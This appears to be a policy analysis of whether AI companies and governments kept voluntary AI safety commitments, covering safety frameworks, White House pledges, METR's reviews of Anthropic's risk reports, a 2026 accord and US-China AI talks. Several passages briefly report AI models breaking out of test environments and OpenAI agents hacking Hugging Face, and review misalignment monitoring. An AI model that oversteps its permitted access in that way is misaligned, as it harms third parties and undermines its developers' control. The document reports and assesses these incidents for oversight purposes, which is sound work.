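The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies shortly after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades combine whether a company published a document with how good that document was, and its quality is a matter of opinion.

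METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler list of which companies have published safety policies. The grouping below follows that list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one after the summit | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
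| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 companies (60 percent) had published safety frameworks, including ten of the original 16 (63 percent). But three of those ten already had frameworks when they promised to write them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such documents to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Of the 13 original companies that did not yet have a framework, seven (54 percent) published one after making the promise.

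The promise probably caused some of these seven companies to publish. Meta published its framework, and Google published a revised version of its own, in the week before the Paris summit. Japan's foreign chip share similarly jumped in the last quarter before its deadline, though no government had threatened the AI companies. xAI had only a draft by February 2025 and published the finished version that August.

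Some of the companies that published nothing have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and Inflection, whose founders had left for Microsoft two months before the summit, was no longer building any. 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body, could argue that they had no model near the frontier. This excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which kept releasing general-purpose models and competing with the leading companies. None of the three Chinese signatories had published. Neither host government had a penalty for companies that failed to publish, and those companies kept whatever credit they had gained by signing.

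### Thresholds that moved

The Midas Project found that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete in every company's published framework, including those of the companies it graded highest. Several frameworks also made important safeguards conditional. Meta's 2025 framework promised security protections for its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

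OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a revised framework that allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

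By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold. Seven outside reviewers reached this finding when they graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, and they called the change "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C-plus, while xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. The institute and several of its reviewers have long argued for stricter limits on AI, and Mistral replied that the institute's approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. These objections matter for the grades but much less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

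The companies' argument about rivals is reasonable, since they face a prisoner's dilemma and restraint by one company alone may do little for safety. But the signatories could see this when they made their promise at Seoul in May 2024, and that promise has no exception for what competitors do. They added the condition later, one company at a time, as their models became more capable and keeping the promise became more likely to require sacrifices.

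This is what Downs and colleagues would predict, since holding back a finished model is by far the deepest promise in the Seoul text and companies face no penalty for abandoning it. The promise to publish, which takes a few months of staff time, has held up much better. Under its new policy, Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The companies have moved from promising restraint toward promising disclosure, which is easier for outsiders to check but does not by itself keep any model off the market.

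The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers two thresholds that have changed since the previous report in February, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. An update doesn't necessarily loosen a threshold, and early thresholds were often crude guesses. But anyone forecasting whether a company will respect its threshold has to specify which version they mean.

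### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The earlier American promises have been scored the most systematically. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated audio and images.

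Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. They then scored each of the 16 companies using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

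| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
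| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is misleading because eight of the 16 companies don't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed automatically. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average falls from 53 to 47 percent.

Wang and colleagues also give two figures for the lowest score, weight security: 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from the data firm Palantir, which has a zero in the summary but a perfect score in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators on protecting weights.

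Companies did best on promises that matched what they already wanted to do. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, which gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

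The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices already fitted the promises better, which would be the same selection effect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. The association might have helped its members comply, or it might have attracted companies that already took safety seriously.

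The study's main limitation is that it scores only public disclosure. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it publishes nothing about it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Only one of the eight commitments required any public reporting. Real compliance on weight security could therefore be much higher than 23 percent, and outsiders cannot check.

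Other choices pushed the scores up. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that pointed the other way. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers scored each item independently and at first disagreed on 24 percent of the items, largely because the White House text was unclear. The 53 percent is best read as the share of promises for which a company had published some plausible evidence, not the share it kept.

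### What an outside reviewer can establish

Disclosure would be more useful if someone independent could test it, and METR's work with Anthropic is the most developed attempt at this. In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, also notes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it led the company to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risks.

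Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

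The terms of the review limited what it could show. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but could not discover facts that Anthropic had omitted. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and methodological details but none of its conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to allow such a critical review is evidence in its favour, though the public still saw the criticism with the company's permission.

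METR had greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The Seoul commitments leave this judgement to the company, and METR was not sure that Anthropic had got it right.

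Outside review can also correct a company's published claims. After reviewing the same section of the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version and issued a second review to cover the changes. Other companies have given outside reviewers less access. For the pilot study *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

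In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by giving evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check, among other things, that the company keeps its commitments, as supervisors do inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last objection is the strongest, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The others are more reason to discount METR's reassurances than its criticisms, because friendly ties would probably make a reviewer too lenient. METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public twice in two months.

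### The September 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) is the newest of these promises. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. All six companies had already agreed to the Seoul commitments, as had Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord.

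*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to set up. Companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. They would also make sure their models do not break into computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's cases to poor operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

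Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The original text also had no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates on 3 December, and the White House published them.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What would show that it had |
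|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named team and its powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, task and access |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | The standards themselves |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | A record that the committee met |

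*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore comply by signing a contract on New Year's Eve. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The board review has the weakest wording. The companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its promise. The European Union's phrase "intends to procure" gave it similar room to fall short.

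Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is still a good one. Financial auditors follow common standards and answer to a regulator, while each AI company could choose its own evaluator, decide how much to show it and keep the findings private.

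As of early December 2026, no deadline had passed. Most of the six companies will probably be able to announce an auditor on time, because four of them had already given METR access for its pilot study and have little new to do. Nvidia and SpaceX have more to do, so whether they hire an auditor by 31 December is a better test of whether the accord changed anything. The January standards will be more informative about all six, if the companies publish them. A standard clear enough for an outsider to tell when a company had broken it would go beyond most of what the companies promised at Seoul.

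In August 2026 the administration also agreed a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others under which the government can review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the text had not been published, and a month later ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Because the text is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have kept their promises. The United States created the same problem for itself with Japan's secret letter in 1986.

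### Which promises have become law

Lawmakers have made some of the Seoul promises compulsory for some of the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. The paper assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear safety.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a voluntary promise becoming a legal duty. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's breach of its own framework. According to Duball, a class action over an incident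 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, cites the law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of companies. Since August 2025, those offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce severe risks and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Protecting models against theft was the White House promise on which companies scored worst. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Commission can demand documents that a company has not published. The Act also covers Mistral, which signed at Seoul but had published no framework by the end of 2025.

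Neither law turns the promise to hold back a dangerous model into a general duty. In California, a company sets its own thresholds and may rewrite them if it explains why, so the state can punish a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it first. A strict commitment in a framework is now a legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less, as one would expect from Guzman's account of credible commitments. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, which is the closest either law comes to the Seoul clause. But the regulator makes that decision, after the company has built the model.

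These duties may not all last. The 2023 signatories said they would follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the United States still lacks most such regulations at the federal level. Congress remains deadlocked, and Trump opposes new AI legislation. His administration has instead proposed overriding state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted the plan (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress did so without a replacement, American companies would go back to relying on voluntary promises at home. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six systems for governing AI and judged such promises to have the weakest design, although they were the ones in operation for the most capable models.

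## What governments have promised one another about AI

Governments' promises to one another about AI mostly concern military systems and private talks, so outsiders can't check them by comparing two versions of a published document. Watchdogs can sometimes do this to show that a company has weakened its safety promises. The closest precedent between the United States and China was a promise about hacking, and outsiders could partly measure whether China kept it.

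### The 2015 promise not to hack for profit

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime, the first by the end of the year and then two a year, and to set up a hotline for urgent cases. There was no treaty or agreed penalty, but the United States had threatened to punish Chinese hacking. In 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets.

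The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Hackers widely believed to be Chinese had recently taken the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the US government, and the agreement did not forbid them to do it again.

Early reports suggested that little had changed. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement. In November the head of American counterintelligence, William Evanina, said he had seen no sign of a change. But in June 2016 another security firm, FireEye, published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China. The study found that the number of break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. In 2017 American intelligence agencies also said in their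 annual threat assessment that Chinese hacking of private industry was significantly below its level before the agreement.

The improvement lasted two or three years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that hacking had dropped dramatically after 2015 but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems. That campaign had begun before the agreement and continued while it was in effect.

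The promise is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the decline in FireEye's data began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke. Observers also point to other causes. Xi was then tightening his control of the army, partly by punishing officers who sold their services on the side, and freelance hacking was an obvious target. The Washington Post reported in late 2015 that the army had cut back its commercial hacking after the 2014 indictments and that the Ministry of State Security was taking over the work. The ministry's hackers were better at hiding, so some of the apparent fall may be hacking that went undetected. The threat of sanctions could also have reduced the hacking.

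The relapse coincided with the trade war of 2018, so China may have complied only while the wider relationship gave it a reason to. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the ministry needed a couple of years to take over from the army. The agreement probably sped up and extended a decline that had already started, but nobody has produced a trustworthy estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

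The arrangements supporting the promise worked for a while. Ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016, and the hotline opened in August 2016, eleven months after the announcement. The Trump administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue that met once, in October 2017. G20 leaders adopted a similar promise within two months of the original.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their readouts, the official summaries published after a meeting. The two leaders also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently.

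The Lima statement is a plain case of the selection effect. The United States already had this policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had said nothing so explicit in public, and six months before Lima an American official had urged Beijing and Moscow to match the American, British and French position. China's public commitment was therefore new, but it probably changed nothing about Chinese forces, because a party leadership that guards its control of nuclear weapons so closely has little reason to let software make a launch decision.

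The Lima statement covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI warnings that might inform that decision. A leader who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only evidence of an attack is an AI system's warning, still controls the decision. Many specialists worry about such warnings. No outsider could detect a breach unless a defector revealed it or a disaster exposed it.

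### What each side published in 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American wording in the table comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the state news agency Xinhua, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and, for Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

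| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
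| Military use (November) | Humans "should always be involved" in military decisions | Nothing on military use. Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control" |

The American and Chinese versions of the September agreement match closely, which makes it more solid than the farm pledges, whose figures only Washington published. The versions differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list used "AI" the next day. Xinhua's longer Chinese account from Shenzhen used the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when relaying Trump's remarks, and the ordinary word for AI when relaying Xi's. The name is a trivial matter, but anyone can check whether it is used, and Beijing either never agreed to the change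 or broke its promise within a day.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's account. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements, so he had a reason to present it as firmly as he could. He also described it in two different ways in the same interview, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would stop a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, as some have done for decades, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave drones to pick every target. The word "involved" is also vague, since it covers a person who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute.

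China may well have agreed to something like this. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. The United States and China have both been reluctant to sign more detailed texts. Reuters reported in February 2026 that only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain signed its declaration, and that neither of the two did. A spoken understanding is easier for both to accept. By 28 November neither side had explained how their understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

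### Did the November dialogue take place?

The public record shows no separate session of the dialogue by early December. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes reported a week later that the talks had not yet taken place (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentioned a session.

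Both governments could still say they kept the promise, because they had promised an "exchange" and the two presidents talked about AI in November. The word "next" implies an earlier exchange, which suggests that they used the term loosely from the start. The earlier exchange was probably the discussion of AI at trade talks just before the Washington summit, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. If a dialogue means a meeting of officials with an agenda, the deadline passed without any sign of one, though officials may have met without announcing it.

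The United States and China moved faster, or at least more publicly, in 2015. Sixty-seven days after Obama and Xi spoke, their ministers held the first cybercrime dialogue in Washington and published a summary. For the AI dialogue, the same interval ended on 1 December 2026. An earlier promise on AI took longer to produce a meeting. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office.

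The evidence that the incident channel exists is weaker. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes noted that nobody had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 2015 hotline took eleven months to open, so a ten-week wait is not evidence of failure, but the channel is still an intended safeguard rather than an existing one.

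The White House did not define an incident either (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. That would cover an AI system's attack on the other country's power grid, but perhaps not a case like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Reporting such a case to Beijing would mean telling a rival what an American model can do and how its developer lost control of it, and China would face the same problem in reporting to Washington. Either government could easily decide that its own incident was not serious enough to report.

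A working line also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but set no date. That memorandum may matter more to the AI channel than the AI dialogue does, because an incident involving weapons would go through the military first.

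### Four summits and their deliverables

Larger groups of governments have made promises about AI at a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could do serious, "even catastrophic", harm and resolved to cooperate. Most of the declaration sets out no specific actions for governments. The promises that can be checked are in statements agreed around the same time and at the next summit, in Seoul.

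| Promise | Made at | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a shared scientific report on AI | Bletchley, November 2023 | Before the next summit | Interim version in May 2024, full report in January 2025, second edition in February 2026 |
| Hold two more summits | Bletchley | After six months and a year | Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025, about three months late |
| Build a network of AI safety institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | None | Launched in November 2024 with ten members |
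| Work out proposals for shared risk thresholds | Seoul | Before the Paris summit | Not delivered |

The scientific report is the clearest success. Yoshua Bengio led it, about 100 experts wrote it, and about 30 governments, including China's, nominated advisers. Britain paid for the staff, so other governments had to do little for the promise to be kept. The interim version came out four days before the Seoul summit. Support has since weakened, and Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

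Safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, so those two reflected existing plans and did not result from summit promises. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had followed by the end of 2024, and France by early 2025. The international network of institutes probably encouraged some of them, because a country needed an institute to participate fully. The institutes' purpose has since changed. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A score based on whether the institutes exist would show nearly full compliance and miss this change.

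The most ambitious promise concerned risk thresholds. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the level at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe unless reduced, with a view to developing proposals before the French summit. Joint thresholds would have given an outside standard to the companies that promised at the same summit to set their own. But governments published no joint proposals by the deadline, and the Paris statement did not mention the lapse. The phrase "with a view to" had not required them to produce any.

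By the Paris summit in February 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and France, the host, wanted to discuss investment and public benefit. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

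The New Delhi summit in February 2026 regained the support of the big powers. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its declaration, which covers access to AI, skills and shared tools. The declaration describes its initiatives as voluntary, and it has no thresholds and no deadline for setting any.

China did not endorse the most demanding texts. It did not join the ten countries and the European Union that backed government testing of models at Bletchley, and it did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, although it took part in that summit. Only the Bletchley and New Delhi summit declarations have both American and Chinese support, and neither contains much that a government could be shown to have broken. Downs and colleagues would expect this, because adding a reluctant party usually means asking less of everyone.

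### What would count as a breach, and who could see it

These promises differ less in how solemn they sound than in whether anyone could prove a breach.

| Promise | What would count as a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific report, summits, institutes | Nothing appears by the date | Anyone |
| Proposals for risk thresholds | No proposals before Paris | Anyone, and it happened |
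| AI dialogue in November 2026 | No exchange that month | The two governments, and the public if they announce their meetings |
| AI incident channel | No line, or a serious incident with no alert | The two governments, and others only if an incident leaks |
| No hacking for commercial gain (2015) | Theft meant to help companies | Victims, security firms and spy agencies, with disputes over motive |
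| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A system that can launch without a human decision | The government that built it, and perhaps a rival's spies |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions (2026) | Unclear without a text | Probably only the armed forces concerned |
| Principles of the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | Almost nothing | Nobody |

The 2015 promise, in the middle of this table, helps show what it takes to see whether a promise is being kept. Thousands of American companies had an interest in finding the intruders, and an entire industry was paid to look for them. Even so, proving a breach meant proving intent, because the plans for a jet engine are useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, and stealing them for the air force was allowed. Nobody can watch a foreign army's targeting software as closely as these companies could watch for intruders.

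Promises can restrain governments even when outsiders can't check them. An official who objects to automating a launch system can point to what the president said in Lima, much as Chayes and Chayes describe officials relying on existing rules. But that influence would leave no public evidence, so a forecaster can't count it or rule it out.

### First step or substitute

Supporters of the summit statements see them as early steps toward something stronger. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and argued that the meeting had helped bring the subject into a more pragmatic framework. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the emphasis in September on working-level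 contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

History gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests less than two months later. Shelton's collection of case studies found that non-binding norms often prepare the way for treaties. Talks are also useful without a treaty, because officials who have met know whom to call. Bessent described the dialogue's aim partly as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a phone number and some acquaintance may be enough for that.

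The sceptical case is that a statement lets leaders claim to have acted, which reduces the pressure on them to do more. The September announcement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter rules on AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The obvious next step after a statement would be global regulation, which the United States has already said it doesn't want.

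Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China was willing to talk to the United States but that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, Sputnik reported. However, Beijing risks little by supporting global rules while Washington blocks them, and it did not join the Seoul text that came closest to setting any.

If early statements led to firmer commitments, later ones should be more specific. The summit statements have become less specific, which supports the sceptics. At Seoul, governments made a promise on thresholds with a deadline, but they made no such promise at Paris or New Delhi. The trend between the United States and China is less clear. Since 2024 the subjects they cover have widened from nuclear weapons to military operations and accidents, and the two governments have at least promised a mechanism. But they published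 the nuclear statement together, while only one of them has described the military understanding.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The useful things to look for there are a dated summary of a dialogue session, the names of the offices at each end of the incident channel, and a sentence on military AI that appears in both governments' readouts.

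## What separated kept promises from broken ones, and how the AI commitments compare

Every promise in this table has a measured outcome, which is not yet possible for most promises about AI. The middle five columns list possible explanations for the outcomes.

| Promise | Ambition against the baseline | Who had to act | Same text from both sides? | Who measured | Leverage that remained | Result |
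|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: foreign chip share above 20% (1986) | More than double, from 8.5% | Private firms, under ministry pressure | Yes, but secret | Both governments, by different formulas | Tariffs imposed, then threatened again | Reached about a year late |
| China: $200 billion of extra purchases (2020) | About 80% above 2017 by 2021 | State and private buyers | Yes | Customs agencies | Little, since tariffs already covered most goods | 57% of target, nothing extra |
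| China: 12 million tons of soybeans (2025) | Below normal trade, far above the boycott | State-owned buyers | No, only Washington gave figures | US farm officials, traders | The tariff truce | About 67% on time, nearly all of it later |
| China: $17 billion a year of other farm goods (2026) | About a third above 2024 | Mostly private buyers | No, only Washington gave figures | Customs agencies | The tariff truce | $7.2 billion in nine months |
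| EU: $750 billion of energy (2025) | More than triple | Private companies | Yes | US customs, and the Commission by a looser count | A tariff threat that did not reach the buyers | 41% of the pace needed |
| Saudi Arabia: $110 billion of arms (2017) | Unclear, partly old orders | The Saudi government | Unclear | The Pentagon | None apparent | About 27% after 18 months |
| China and US: no hacking for commercial gain (2015) | End of a known practice | Armies and spy agencies | Yes | Security firms, US intelligence | Indictments and a sanctions threat | Sharp fall, relapse within three years |
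| G7 summit promises (to 2021) | Often little new | Governments | Yes | University researchers | Other members' opinion | 62% fully met |
| Rich countries: $100 billion a year of climate finance (2009) | About double the 2013 level | Governments and private investors | Yes | OECD | Pressure at annual conferences | 83% on time, reached two years late |
| Copenhagen emissions targets (2009–10) | From easy to demanding | Governments, through whole economies | Each wrote its own | National inventories, researchers | None | 22 of 34 countries, or 3 of 8 pledges |
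| Global Methane Pledge (2021) | 30% cut against a rising trend | Farms, gas firms, waste sites | Yes | Researchers | None | Up 3.5% by 2023 |
| 1,041 companies' emissions targets for 2020 | 24% cut on average | The companies | One-sided | The companies | Almost none | 61% met, 31% dropped |

The twelve cases are a small and lopsided sample. Four involve China, and researchers tend to study promises that are easy to measure. Anyone who fills in the table's columns already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to find patterns. A counterexample is therefore more informative here than another case that fits.

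### Exact figures, legal force and matching texts

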